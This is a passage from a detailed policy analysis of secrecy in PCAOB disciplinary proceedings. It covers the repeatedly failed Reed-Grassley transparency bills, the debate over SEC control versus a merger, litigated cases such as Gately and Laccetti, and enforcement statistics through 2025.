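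Reed and Grassley tried again in 2013, arguing that timely disclosure would deter violations (Office of Senator Jack Reed, *Reed, Grassley Seek to Increase Transparency at Accounting Watchdog*, 2013). That bill also failed, as did another in 2017. Reed said of the 2017 version that investors and companies "should be aware when the auditors and accountants they rely on have been charged" (The Trusted Professional, *Proposed Bill Would Make PCAOB Disciplinary Proceedings Public*). They introduced the bill again in April 2019, and it died in the Senate Banking Committee (LegiScan, *PCAOB Enforcement Transparency Act of 2019*, 2019).

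They reintroduced the bill in June 2021 with the same wording as before, a spokesman for Reed told Flook (2021), in *Senate Bill would Open up PCAOB Disciplinary Proceedings*. It would have opened disciplinary cases to the public unless the board ordered otherwise, on its own initiative or at a party's request. This version reached a committee hearing in September 2022 but went no further, according to ProPublica's *PCAOB Enforcement Transparency Act of 2021* (2021).

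Reed and Grassley introduced the latest version, the U.S. Senate's *PCAOB Enforcement Transparency Act of 2025* (2025), on September 19, 2025. It went to the Banking Committee the same day, and Congress Docket's *PCAOB Enforcement Transparency Act of 2025* (2025) showed no further action by mid-2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

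The bill did not pass in fifteen years, even though it was short and had a sponsor from each party. In 2022 Ho thought the likely reason was lobbying by the AICPA and the four largest firms. The profession did oppose the bill and regularly lobbied on it, but that does not prove that lobbying stopped it. Most bills die in committee, and few voters have heard of the PCAOB.

### The SEC's chairs and the present board

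Goelzer said in 2010 that the board would need the SEC's support to get the law changed. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC under President Biden, avoided giving that support. When a moderator pressed him at a July 2022 event on whether Congress should open the board's cases to the public, he instead recalled advising Senator Paul Sarbanes while Congress was writing the law. He remembered debates about the board's place beside the SEC and the Justice Department, and said that because those two could already bring public cases, the board had "a little bit different role".

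That may explain why Congress closed the proceedings in 2002, but it is a weak reason to keep them closed. When only the PCAOB has charged a firm, the SEC's power to bring a public case does not help the firm's clients. Among the board's chairs, Goelzer and his successor James Doty asked for open proceedings, while Erica Williams, who led the board when Gensler spoke, told Ho that she deferred to Congress.

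The present board appears to have taken no public position on whether proceedings should be open. In July 2026 it asked for comments on the PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026). In the draft, the board promises more "transparency" in enforcement, which it intends to achieve by explaining its principles, priorities and processes. The draft contains no proposal to open hearings or to ask Congress for the power to do so.

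The board was under little pressure to go further. It had received 71 comment letters on its priorities, and *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026–2030, seeks public feedback* (Ho, 2026) does not list open hearings among the five main themes. Even the Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026), writing for investor, labor and consumer groups, focused its requests for more transparency on inspections. For example, it wanted the board to publish a list of the companies whose audits it inspects.

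One current board member has complained about delays in disciplinary cases, though not about their secrecy. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*, the member said that the law limits the board's ability "to get bad actors off the street quickly", partly because an appeal to the SEC suspends the sanction. The member suggested letting the SEC take the lead in cases where it can act faster. This would also make contested charges in those cases public without any new law, so the accused firms would lose the confidentiality that the profession has defended in Congress for years.

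## The arguments for political control, for independence and for a merger with the SEC

Republicans have proposed several times since 2020 to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. Letting the SEC lead some disciplinary cases would be a small step toward that. Some defenders of political control want the merger, while others only want the SEC to fully use the powers it already has. Investor groups and many former regulators instead want a board that is more independent of each new administration.

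### The case for political control

The board can charge a compulsory fee and end an accountant's career, though nobody elects it. Voters can reach it only by electing a President who appoints different SEC commissioners, and Paul Atkins's defense of close supervision relies on this chain of responsibility. If the support fee functions as a tax, as he says, then someone who answers to elected officials should decide how large it is. (The argument also has a constitutional version, about the President's power over people who enforce the law.)

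Atkins used to sound less critical of audit regulation. As an SEC commissioner in 2005, he said that the profession "fell down on the job and got what it deserved in the Act", according to CFA Institute's *H.R. 1 ("One Big Beautiful Bill Act")* (2025), a letter to senators from a large association of investment professionals. His position is compatible with a strong regulator, as long as the SEC directs it.

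Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, indicated that direction in December 2025. According to the law firm Gunderson Dettmer's *A New Day at the PCAOB*, he wanted inspectors to concentrate on firms' quality-management systems instead of reviewing individual audits, and the board to be more responsive when it writes standards. An elected government can reasonably have a view on where inspectors should spend their time, since the question has no purely technical answer. But the audit firms also have a stake in it, because an inspector who reviews an individual audit is more likely to find the kind of error that leads to a charge.

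The firms' complaints about the board's agenda from 2022 to 2025 fit this argument. In 2023 the board, then led by Erica Williams, proposed that auditors look harder for signs that a client had broken the law, including laws that have little to do with accounting. Firms objected that they would need legal expertise they did not have and would have to charge clients much more. Two of the five board members, both accountants, voted against the proposal, which did not take effect. In 2024 the board adopted rules, which also did not take effect, requiring firms to report figures such as partners' workloads and staff turnover. Firms said that these figures would mislead readers without context and that reporting them would burden smaller firms most.

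Public companies and their shareholders would have paid for much of this extra work, and an unelected board may give such costs too little weight. But political control had produced the Williams board, which Gary Gensler's SEC appointed. So the firms were objecting to how one administration had used its control, and the next administration could stop the agenda without a merger.

Supporters of political control also have to explain how voters would exercise it. Hardly anyone chooses a President for his views on auditing standards, but the large firms follow every appointment to the SEC and the board. Political supervision may therefore make the board more answerable to the firms than to the public. Supporters reply that independence doesn't remove the firms' influence either, since the board recruits from the profession and relies on its expertise. A President who wants tougher audits could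 correct a board that has grown too friendly with the firms, but only if he has authority over it.

### The case for independence

Investor groups point to the collapse of the Public Oversight Board in 2002. The board's members wrote a history of its last years, *Road to Reform*, which CFA Institute quotes at length. It describes how the board's funding was cut off and how its review of whether auditors were independent of their clients stalled. The members finally quit because the SEC decided to design a new regulator in private talks with the profession's trade association and the five largest firms. The SEC had promised to consult the board but told it about the plan only on the day of the announcement. The episode suggests that the SEC can side with the firms, so a regulator may need to be independent of the SEC as well as of the profession.

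In April 2002 the House voted 334 to 90 for a bill that would have left more to the SEC, letting it recognize private bodies to oversee auditors and decide much of their design. The Senate's bill specified the new board's powers, membership and funding in detail. After WorldCom's fraud came to light that summer, Congress largely adopted the Senate's approach to audit oversight, by 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. The final law still gave the SEC power over the board's members, rules, budget and sanctions. The 2002 record therefore supports independence from the profession more clearly than independence from the SEC, although the members' staggered terms and the limits on dismissing them suggest that Congress wanted some independence from the SEC too.

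In 2025, dozens of former regulators and academics wrote to senators to oppose a merger (Ho, 2025, *Former Regulators, Academics Say Provision to Eliminate PCAOB Violates Byrd Rule*). The Council of Institutional Investors sent its own letter a day later, according to CFO Dive. The PCAOB Investor Advisory Group, which advises the board but writes independently of it, credited both the board and the SEC with making American markets efficient.

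CFA Institute argued that auditing standards should rest on evidence and not on "the political whims of the moment". Audit firms have some reason to agree, even when they dislike a particular rule. A large firm trains thousands of people and builds software around each standard, so it loses money if one administration adopts a standard and the next repeals it.

CFA Institute's argument from results was weaker. It pointed out that the United States has had no repeat of Enron and Arthur Andersen since 2002, and contrasted this with scandals such as Carillion in Britain, Wirecard in Germany and Luckin Coffee in China. But Britain had an audit regulator outside the profession when Carillion failed, and Luckin's shares traded on Nasdaq. Audits have also failed in the United States since the PCAOB was created. In 2017 a federal judge found that PwC had been negligent in its audits of Colonial,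 an Alabama banking company that collapsed in 2009 after a huge mortgage fraud. Sarbanes-Oxley also made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, so any improvement cannot be attributed to the board alone.

CFA Institute's complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. The SEC criticized the PCAOB's budgets while quietly approving similar increases for the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes accounting rules and is funded by a similar fee. FASB members earned $1 million to $1.3 million, about twice as much as PCAOB members, yet politicians attacked only the PCAOB's salaries. CFA Institute concluded that the critics' real target was the PCAOB's power over auditors. That may be right, but politicians may instead see less need to watch the FASB because it does not inspect or punish anyone.

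### The case for a merger

The fullest official argument for a merger is in *SEC Reform and Restructuring Act* (2024), the House Financial Services Committee's report on an earlier version of the current bill. The SEC must already approve the board's rules, so the committee's Republican majority thought that combining the two bodies would remove duplication and "bureaucratic hurdles". It cited their whistleblower protection programs as an example of overlap. It also expected the SEC to do better cost-benefit analysis.

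A merger could shorten disciplinary cases too, because it would presumably remove one of the two levels of appeal before a case reaches court. It would also make it clearer who is to blame for bad audit regulation, because the SEC could no longer blame a separate board.

CFA Institute replied that the two bodies duplicate little of each other's work. The SEC does not register or inspect audit firms, and it checks auditing standards but does not write them. The two staffs divide enforcement cases or work on them together. An SEC official named Wolfe largely confirmed this at a conference in 2025, saying that standard setting and inspections would be new responsibilities for the SEC but that it already shared jurisdiction over enforcement, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Staff Preparing in Case PCAOB Is Eliminated*.

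More than half of the board's 900 or so employees work on inspections, so most of its costs would continue after a merger unless the SEC inspected less. Abolishing the five board seats would save $3 million to $4 million a year, about 1% of the 2025 budget. Critics can fairly say that the two enforcement staffs and the two-step approval of standards duplicate work, but ending that duplication wouldn't save much.

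The audit firms' view of a merger is hard to establish. CFA Institute noted that the profession had often criticized the board's rules but was silent about the 2025 plan, and interpreted that silence as support. The firms may also have been unsure how a merger would affect them. The AICPA had said in February 2025 that it would like to "help with setting standards" if the SEC took over.

### The attempts of 2020 to 2025

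The first Trump administration proposed a merger in its budget for fiscal 2021, published in February 2020. The proposal would have moved the board's work into the SEC from 2022 to reduce duplication and ambiguity. Congress did not act on it.

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a bill in May 2024 to merge the PCAOB with the SEC. His colleague Ann Wagner of Missouri included it in a larger package of SEC reforms, which the House Financial Services Committee approved 27 to 22. The committee asked the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) for a cost estimate but had not received one when it published its report in November. The package never became law.

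In 2025 Republicans tried a faster route, reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. The committee approved a merger provision by 30 to 22 on a party-line vote, as Accounting Today's *House finance budget bill nixes PCAOB, curbs CFPB funding* reported. The House passed it on May 22, by 215 to 214, as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act.

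The provision gave the SEC up to a year to take over. The text that the committee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) considered would have sent the board's unspent fees to the Treasury, shared its intellectual property with the SEC, and referred pending disciplinary cases to the SEC or other regulators. The board's existing standards and processes would have stayed in force until the SEC changed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). The support fee would have ended. CFA Institute understood the plan to mean lower pay for any staff the SEC hired and expected the best of them to leave. It also worried that the inspectors who remained would be lenient with firms where they might soon want a job.

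The CBO estimated that the provision would reduce the federal deficit by $771 million over ten years. The estimate left out what the SEC would spend on the same work because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the scoring rules exclude future SEC appropriations.

CFA Institute traced the whole saving to an accounting assumption. The federal budget records the fee as revenue and the board's spending as an outlay. Budget officials assume that a fee like this reduces other tax revenue by about 25% of its value, partly because companies deduct it from taxable profits. If the board collects and spends $100, it therefore appears to add $25 to the deficit, and abolishing it appears to save $25. CFA Institute could not get official confirmation of this calculation, but the numbers roughly fit. A quarter of the board's $399.7 million budget is about $100 million a year, or $900 million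 over the nine years after the takeover. The tax effect may be real, but taxpayers would gain from it only if the SEC did the work for much less or found another way to pay for it.

The House committee did not need this money to meet its instructions to save at least $1 billion. Its provisions together saved $5.1 billion, including $3.9 billion from a cut to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

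The Senate Banking Committee released its own version on June 6. Bloomberg Law's *Senate GOP Plan Erases Audit Board, Curbs SEC Oversight Fees* (2025) reported that this version would also have stopped the SEC from paying for the new work with the transaction fees it charges on securities trades. Those fees cover most of the SEC's costs.

The plan failed because of the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions out of a reconciliation bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental to a change in policy. On June 19 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, decided that the rule applied (Flook, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*, 2025). Keeping the merger in the bill would have taken 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats. The Banking Committee dropped the provision a week later (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Escapes GOP Bid to Scrap the Enron-era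 Agency*, 2025). The ruling was about procedure, so it did not settle whether a merger was a good idea.

### The 2026 bill

Wagner introduced a new version of her package, H.R. 9329, on June 18, 2026. In her office's statement, *Wagner Introduces SEC Reform Package* (2026), she said she wanted a "more accountable process" at the SEC. The Financial Services Committee approved the bill on June 30, by 28 votes to 23 according to Modern Action, and on September 3 it was placed on the calendar of bills awaiting a House vote. FastDemocracy's *SEC Reform and Restructuring Act* (2026) lists no later action. The bill is not part of a reconciliation package, so it would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, and it too will lapse when the current Congress ends.

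The bill would replace the board with an Office of Public Accounting Oversight under the SEC's chief accountant (Wagner, 2026, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9329*). It differs from the 2025 House plan in several ways.

| | 2025 House plan | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Within one year | After two years |
| Support fee | Ends | SEC may keep charging it |
| Existing standards | Stay until the SEC changes them | Become SEC rules |
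| Pending cases | Go to the SEC or other regulators | No provision |
| Staff | SEC may hire them, on lower pay | No provision |

The CBO's figure of $771 million does not carry over to this bill, because most of that saving came from ending the fee.

Some less noticed clauses of the bill would also weaken audit regulation. The bill would repeal the fixed schedule of inspections and require only "a continuing program of inspections". It would also repeal the special fines for auditors, which would probably leave the SEC to rely on its general penalty powers. Another part of the package would count several breaches with a common cause as a single violation under those powers. A firm that repeated the same mistake in twenty audits might then face one fine instead of twenty. New auditing standards would be SEC rules, so they would have to pass the stricter cost-benefit test that the package sets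 for the SEC.

### Closed cases and inspection files after a merger

A merger would not automatically open disciplinary cases to the public. The 2026 bill would repeal section 105 of Sarbanes-Oxley, including the respondent's veto over a public hearing and the automatic stay during an appeal. But it would also turn all of the board's rules into SEC rules, including the one that keeps hearings private. It would require the SEC to create "fair procedures" for discipline but doesn't specify whether hearings should be public. The SEC could hold public hearings, as it usually does, or keep the board's practice for auditors. Either choice would need only a rule, so a later SEC could reverse it.

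The 2025 plan was less clear. It used section 105 to decide where pending cases should go but did not repeal it. The SEC would have inherited the board's closed procedure while keeping its own public one, and might have been able to choose between them.

Audit firms have their own reasons to be wary of the merger, because the 2026 bill would probably end the inspection privilege. The privilege is part of section 105, and the bill does not replace it, even for files the board collected under the old promise of confidentiality. The SEC could still refuse some requests under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, but those exemptions do not bind a judge in a lawsuit, and the other protections the SEC could claim are narrower. Firms would also lose the right to keep criticisms of their quality control private by fixing the defects. If firms are as guarded without confidentiality as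 they have long said they would be, the SEC's inspectors would learn less than the board's do.

Audit files contain board minutes and internal correspondence, and CFA Institute also warned public companies that SEC inspectors could pass what they found there to colleagues investigating those companies. The warning is fair but a little overstated, because the PCAOB may already share its files with the SEC.

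### Agreements with foreign regulators

More than half of the board's inspections are of foreign firms, according to CFA Institute, which cites the board. In many countries it can inspect only under an agreement with the local regulator, and some of these agreements took years to negotiate. The SEC's accounting staff told Democrats on the House committee in 2025 that the agreements would need renegotiation, and that few people at the SEC had experience inspecting audit firms.

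Rep. Ann Wagner's bill provides that nothing in it invalidates an existing agreement. Her office's *Section-by-Section* goes further and describes the agreements as "fully valid after the transition". But Congress cannot make a foreign government accept a new partner. A regulator in Paris or Beijing that agreed to deal with a private nonprofit corporation may object to giving the same access to a federal agency that also prosecutes companies.

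China, the hardest case, first gave the board full access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong in 2022, after more than a decade of refusals. CFA Institute believes the board's separate legal status helped persuade it, though nobody outside the Chinese government can be sure. The risk of losing that access is serious because the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 bans trading in a company's shares on American markets if a foreign government blocks inspection of its auditor for two years. Congress shortened the limit from three years in 2022, but CFA Institute's letter gave the old figure and said that every foreign company could lose its listing. Chinese companies could face a ban sooner than the letter suggested, while most others probably would not face one at all, because the ban applies only where a foreign authority blocks inspection.

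### Who would control the money

The 2025 House plan would have paid for audit oversight from the SEC's annual budget, so future spending would have depended, as the Congressional Research Service noted, on what Congress approved. The Senate version also ruled out transaction fees. Congress could still have paid for the work from general taxes, so CFA Institute went too far in thinking that this version amounted to abolishing audit oversight. But with tax funding, the inspectors would have had to compete for money every year with the rest of the government.

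The 2026 bill would take away the board's main protection from Congress, although it looks safer because it lets the support fee continue. Wagner's office describes the fee as going to the new SEC office. Current law exempts both the board and the FASB from the procedures for appropriating public funds, and the bill would keep that exemption only for the FASB. It also keeps the sentence under which the FASB's receipts are not public money, but the matching sentence for the new office breaks off before its verb, as it did in the 2024 version. A federal agency normally needs an appropriation before it can spend what it collects, so the SEC could charge companies the full fee but be able to spend only what Congress approves.

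Some supporters of political control may welcome this, since voters can reach members of Congress more easily than SEC commissioners. Audit firms would also find members of Congress easier to reach.

### Evidence that would decide between them

Supporters of political control would need to show that the SEC can set the board's priorities without influencing which firms it charges. One test would be whether inspectors grade similar audits differently after a change of president. Supporters would also need a better estimate of what the rules on workloads and staff turnover would have cost, and what investors would have gained, to show whether the firms' complaints about the Williams board were justified.

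Defenders of independence need to show that political direction makes audits worse. They could compare how often companies later had to correct audited accounts in years of close SEC control and in years of looser control. It would be hard to separate the effect of SEC control from the effects of recessions and changes in accounting rules, and an independent board's good record could be due more to its money and legal powers than to its independence. Even clear results would not persuade everyone, because some voters may prefer lighter regulation and accept a greater risk of bad audits.

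The case for a merger is easier to check, and much of it could be checked before Congress votes. The bill's sponsors could publish a budget for the new office that includes the cost of moving, along with written assurances from the main foreign regulators. They could also amend the bill to specify whether hearings are public, whether the old files stay privileged and whether the SEC may spend the fee without an appropriation. The SEC's record of cases against auditors would also be useful. If its caseload has varied more between administrations than the board's has, a merger would make audit enforcement less steady.

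## What litigated cases show about delay and harm

Outsiders can study a contested PCAOB case only if the board imposed a sanction or the respondent went to court. The known cases are therefore few, and in most of them the SEC agreed with the board. But they are enough to check two of the reformers' claims: that a contested case can stay hidden for years, and that auditors keep working in the meantime.

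### Gately & Associates

James Gately was the owner and only employee of an accounting firm in Florida. PCAOB inspectors began trying to arrange a routine inspection in early 2007. Between September and December he missed five deadlines to give them either information about the firm or the files of two audits they had chosen, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Gately & Associates, LLC* (2010). He was receiving medical treatment far from his files, a court had restricted his travel, and he reported a stolen computer and later a house fire. The inspectors postponed several times and agreed to work remotely. Gately considered giving up the firm's registration more than once, which would have allowed him to avoid the inspection.

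In April 2008 the board charged Gately and his firm with failing to cooperate. He did not dispute the missed deadlines, so the hearing officer ruled without a hearing. The board upheld the ruling, permanently barring Gately and revoking the firm's registration. In June 2009 he became the first respondent to appeal to the SEC, which ruled against him on August 5, 2010. The case took about 28 months from the charge to the SEC's decision, even though few facts were in dispute.

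The 29 audit reports that Modesti and other reformers cite date from those months. The reports are good evidence of risk but not of loss, because nobody has shown that any of them was wrong. Gately had also issued 14 reports in the months before the charge. The SEC wrote that it had "no basis on this record" to judge whether those met the board's standards, since he had never handed over the audit files. Investors had no way of knowing that they were relying on an auditor whom nobody had managed to inspect. A public charge would have warned them about the 29 later reports, but it would have come too late for the 14 earlier ones, which included reports on both of the companies the inspectors had picked.

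Modesti also slightly overstated the secrecy when he said that the charges became public only when the SEC upheld the sanctions. In October 2009, the SEC had rejected Gately's request for a closed review in its *Order Denying Request for Non-Public Hearing*. It gave him ten days to ask for protection of particular details, and it later granted part of a request about his medical condition. Someone searching the SEC's records might therefore have found the case months before the SEC ruled on the sanctions, though few investors would have thought to look there.

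Since the 2009 order, the SEC has continued to treat its reviews of board sanctions as public, so an appeal puts a case on the public record even while the stay is in effect. The partial protection for Gately suggests that a regulator can make a case public without publishing a respondent's medical history.

### Mark Laccetti

Mark Laccetti had just become a partner at Ernst & Young, one of the four largest accounting firms, when he ran the audit of the 2004 figures for the American subsidiary of Taro, an Israeli drug manufacturer. The subsidiary sold drugs to wholesalers at a list price. When a wholesaler resold them to a hospital or pharmacy that had negotiated a lower price, Taro owed the wholesaler the difference, called a chargeback. Taro had to estimate these payments in advance and hold a reserve for them. If the reserve was too small, its reported sales would be too high.

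In 2007 Taro corrected its accounts, raising the chargeback reserve for the end of 2004 from $2.37 million to $95.4 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Mark E. Laccetti, CPA* (2016). Laccetti had known that the company had no formal process for estimating its sales allowances. His team asked for an analysis of the reserves and never received one. While they were waiting, he told a colleague to draft the closing memorandum concluding that the reserves were fine.

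The board charged Laccetti on October 20, 2009. After a nine-day hearing, the hearing officer found that he had been reckless, suspended him for six months and fined him $25,000. The officer also found that the enforcement staff had not proved breaches of four other auditing standards. Both sides appealed. The board reinstated two of those four charges, raised the fine to $85,000 and barred Laccetti, but allowed him to ask for readmission after two years. The SEC upheld that decision in 2016, and the D.C. Circuit overturned it in 2018.

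### Where the time went

| | Gately | Laccetti |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Missed deadlines, September to December 2007 | Audit of 2004 accounts |
| Charge | April 2008 | October 20, 2009 |
| Hearing officer's decision | After August 2008 | April 20, 2011 |
| Board's decision | By June 2009 | January 26, 2015 |
| Appeal to the SEC | June 26, 2009 | March 12, 2015 |
| Earliest likely public record | October 2009 | March 2015 |
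| SEC's ruling | August 5, 2010 | September 2, 2016 |
| Stay lifted, so the board could publish | October 22, 2010 | October 21, 2016 |
| Charge to earliest public record | About 18 months | About 65 months |
| Charge to end of stay | About 30 months | 84 months |

The public could not have learned of the charge against Laccetti for almost five and a half years. The case became public when his lawyer, Zweifach, appealed to the SEC in *In the Matter of Mark E. Laccetti, CPA* (2015) and attached the board's decision, which the SEC posted on its website. The board had sent the SEC the same decision a month earlier, with a letter explaining that the board could not yet make the decision public.

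The board caused most of this delay. The two sides finished their written arguments in October 2011, and the board heard them in person in March 2012 but took another 34 months to decide. Laccetti had no control over that, and the enforcement staff had appealed too. Secrecy may have let the board take its time, because nobody outside knew that a decision was due. This may have contributed more to the delay than any encouragement secrecy gave Laccetti to drag the case out, which is the effect reformers describe.

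Laccetti's case was very probably one of the two unfinished ones against partners at major firms that Modesti mentioned in September 2010. It stayed closed to the public for another four and a half years.

Even a ruling by the SEC does not always end the stay at once. Gately's bar took effect 78 days after the SEC upheld it. The board had to ask whether the stay was still in force, and the SEC ended it in an *Order Terminating Stay* (2010). Laccetti's stay lasted 49 days after the ruling, partly because he opposed the board's request to lift it. In 2013 the SEC took eight days after its ruling to lift the stay for S.W. Hatfield, an accounting firm. In 2012 it had lifted the stay in its ruling against R.E. Bassie & Co., a firm that had withheld documents from investigators. The SEC could avoid the delay by lifting the stay in its ruling every time. It can also lift a stay before it rules,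 but it didn't do so for Gately, whose case was well suited to it.

Laccetti argued that announcing the sanction before a court had heard his appeal would cause him irreparable harm. The SEC replied in its *Order Terminating Automatic Stay* (2016) that the board's findings were already public. It also thought publication on the board's website would be useful because people interested in audit discipline would look there.

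If cases had opened to the public at the hearing officer's decision, instead of at the charge, people would have learned of Laccetti's case in April 2011, nearly four years before they did. They would also have known from the start which accusations the hearing officer had rejected.

### Why the court set aside Laccetti's sanctions

Before his interview with the board's investigators in 2007, Laccetti asked to bring an accountant to help his lawyers with technical questions. Modesti refused, and the four-day interview went ahead without one. The board explained that the accountant worked for Ernst & Young, which might use him to monitor the investigation.

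In *Mark E. Laccetti v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018), Judge Brett Kavanaugh found this illogical because a lawyer from Ernst & Young was already in the room. The refusal was also too broad, because Modesti's letter had ruled out any technical expert during the interview. The board could instead have told Laccetti to bring an accountant from outside the firm.

The court also held that the board had broken its own rules, which give witnesses a right to counsel. In 1985 another court had interpreted a similar right in federal law to include expert help for the lawyer, and the board did not dispute that interpretation. Years before this case, the board had also told its staff to let technical consultants attend.

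As a fallback, the board argued that the mistake had made no difference. Kavanaugh rejected this because the SEC had conceded that the decision to charge Laccetti "may have been based in part upon" the interview. The court left the board free to start a new case if the law still allowed one. In July 2018 the SEC cancelled the sanctions, noting in its *Order Vacating Disciplinary Action and Cancelling Sanction* (2018) that Laccetti had not contested the finding that he broke the rules.

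Supporters of closed proceedings can fairly cite this case. If the charge had been public from 2009, Laccetti would have been publicly accused for more than eight years before a court found that the board had treated him unlawfully. Closed proceedings cut that to about three years. They could not prevent all of the public exposure, because the secrecy ends before a case reaches the federal courts, where judges from outside the board and the SEC first review it.

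But the court did not find that Laccetti had done a good audit. Investors who read about the charge in 2009 would have learned something true about his work, even though the board had gathered some of its evidence unfairly. The hearing officer's rejection of four accusations supports the profession's view better than the court's ruling does, because it concerned the facts. A public charge would have accused Laccetti of breaches that the staff could not prove to the hearing officer, although the board later disagreed about two of them.

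### How rarely cases are litigated

Almost all of the board's published sanctions come from settlements. According to *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, a yearly count by the consulting firm Cornerstone Research, no litigated case took effect in 2024, so all 40 of that year's auditing actions were settlements. In 2025 the board settled 36 of its 37 cases of all kinds. Over the two years, settlements made up 87 of 88 cases, including those for late filings and refusals to cooperate.

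The exception was probably the case of accountant Ronaldo Ocampo. A notice of March 13, 2025 declared the hearing officer's decision against him final, which normally means neither side asked the board to review it. Lawyers for two unnamed accountants suing the board mention the notice in a court filing (Ryan, Norman, Potter and colleagues, 2025, *Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

These shares understate how often respondents contest charges, because they cover only cases that have ended in a sanction. The two accountants are contesting charges that none of the counts include. The board charged one of them in December 2022 with leading an effort to alter an audit file before an inspection and then lying to investigators. It charged the other in September 2023 with failing to properly test a client's revenue estimates. Both cases were on hold in September 2025, and the older case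 had by then been closed to the public for 33 months. The board's chief hearing officer had also retired, and nobody had replaced him.

Some respondents fight before they settle. King & Spalding's *PCAOB and Anonymous Accounting Firm Stipulate to Dismissal of Case* (2025) describes an accounting firm that sued over the board's disciplinary process and dropped the suit when the board accepted its settlement offer in September 2025. In a yearly count, such a case looks the same as one in which the respondent never objected.

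Closed proceedings have protected the two accountants less than the law seems to promise. Their former employers settled first, and the board published orders against the firms. According to Ryan and colleagues, the findings in those orders are in substance the same as the accusations against their clients. The public can therefore already read the board's version of events, though not the accountants' defense. People who know the firms may be able to guess whom the board has charged.

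### Why respondents settle

The high share of settlements may mean that most respondents accept the outcome as fair. The public appeals give this some support, because the people who fought longest mostly did not contest the facts. Gately admitted missing the deadlines, the SEC called the facts of the Bassie case "largely undisputed", and by the time his case reached the SEC, Laccetti was challenging only the procedure. So many of the respondents who settled probably had no better defense.

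Respondents may instead settle because they fear what the board will eventually publish. A firm that expects to lose knows that its clients will read the findings. Settling lets it negotiate the wording and the penalty, and end the case. It may accept a finding it considers unfair because the likely alternative is a harsher one after years of legal fees. Laccetti's experience would encourage a cautious lawyer to settle, since his fine more than tripled on appeal and his six-month suspension became a bar of at least two years.

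But a closed case stays secret for good if the respondent wins, so someone with a decent defense and a reputation to protect has good reason to go to a hearing. Sanctions from contested cases may be rare because few respondents have a decent defense, or because respondents with a decent defense win at their hearings and never appear in the count.

### The cases nobody outside can count

In its *Defendant's Memorandum in Support of Its Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the PCAOB accepts that Congress has prohibited it from disclosing decisions that impose no sanction. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the board charged an innocent person, the staff presented a good case badly, or the board dropped a sound case because it lacked money or courage.

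Cornerstone Research counted one contested case that the board won in 2024 and 2025. If the board had also lost eight, it would have lost eight of the nine contested cases that ended in those years. The published figures would still be 87 settlements and one litigated sanction, the same as if it had lost none.

The missing cases also skew the public evidence toward the reformers. The SEC upheld the sanctions against Gately, Bassie and Hatfield, so in hindsight earlier publicity would not seem unfair to them. The profession's best example would be an accountant whom the board charged and then completely cleared, but the law keeps such cases secret. Reformers lose evidence too, because they cannot point to a guilty auditor who escaped through a weak prosecution.

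Secrecy may even put respondents at a disadvantage at their own hearings. Ryan and colleagues point out that the enforcement staff take part in every case, so they can consult all the earlier unpublished rulings, while the accountants they charge cannot. The PCAOB answers that nobody suffers from not having these rulings because they are not binding in later cases. That is only partly convincing, since even a nonbinding ruling can help a lawyer predict which arguments a hearing officer is likely to accept. The accountants' lawyers say the board could share the decisions without revealing who the successful respondents were.

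## How few sanctions there have been and what the count means

The board's published sanctions are the best record of how often it punishes auditors, though they leave out every case it lost. Cornerstone Research counts 407 auditing actions completed from 2005, when the board finished its first case, to the end of 2025, or about 19 a year. These are cases about breaches of auditing, independence or quality-control standards. Cornerstone counts late filings and refusals to cooperate separately.

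### Actions and fines since 2005

| Year | Auditing actions | Year | Auditing actions | Year | Auditing actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 4 | 2012 | 8 | 2019 | 24 |
| 2006 | 3 | 2013 | 12 | 2020 | 12 |
| 2007 | 9 | 2014 | 15 | 2021 | 18 |
| 2008 | 4 | 2015 | 34 | 2022 | 29 |
| 2009 | 6 | 2016 | 43 | 2023 | 37 |
| 2010 | 5 | 2017 | 43 | 2024 | 40 |
| 2011 | 6 | 2018 | 22 | 2025 | 33 |

Fines totaled about $5 million in the first ten years, and in three of those years the board fined nobody, according to the review of 2024 in Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. The number of cases peaked in 2016 and 2017, but fines peaked in 2024, at $35.5 million. They fell to $17.6 million in 2025, still above the average of the previous five years.

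The yearly numbers need care because they count cases by when they ended, which may be many years after the audit, and because they depend on how the enforcement staff work. *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors* (Forman and Karageorge, 2026) found that more than a third of the board's cases from 2022 to 2024 came from sweeps, in which the staff investigate several firms at once for the same breach. Some sweeps were about Form AP, a filing that names the partner in charge of an audit (Ho, 2026, *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025 Amid SEC and PCAOB Leadership Changes*). A dozen cases about a late form take far less work than one contested case about a bad audit.

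Through 2025, the board imposed $112.2 million in fines across cases of all kinds. That would cover about fifteen weeks of its 2025 budget, which was $399.7 million. The comparison gives a sense of scale but doesn't measure value for money, because most of the budget pays for inspections and the board does not keep the fines.

Cornerstone's totals for cases of all kinds are slightly inconsistent. Its review of 2024 counted 487 since 2005, and the board finished 37 more in 2025, which makes 524, but the review of 2025 gives 538. The counts of auditing actions match, so the 14 extra cases must be about filings or cooperation. They must also date from before 2020, because both reviews give the same yearly totals for 2020 to 2024. Cornerstone has apparently changed how it classifies some cases. The series in the table is unaffected.

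### Who pays the fines

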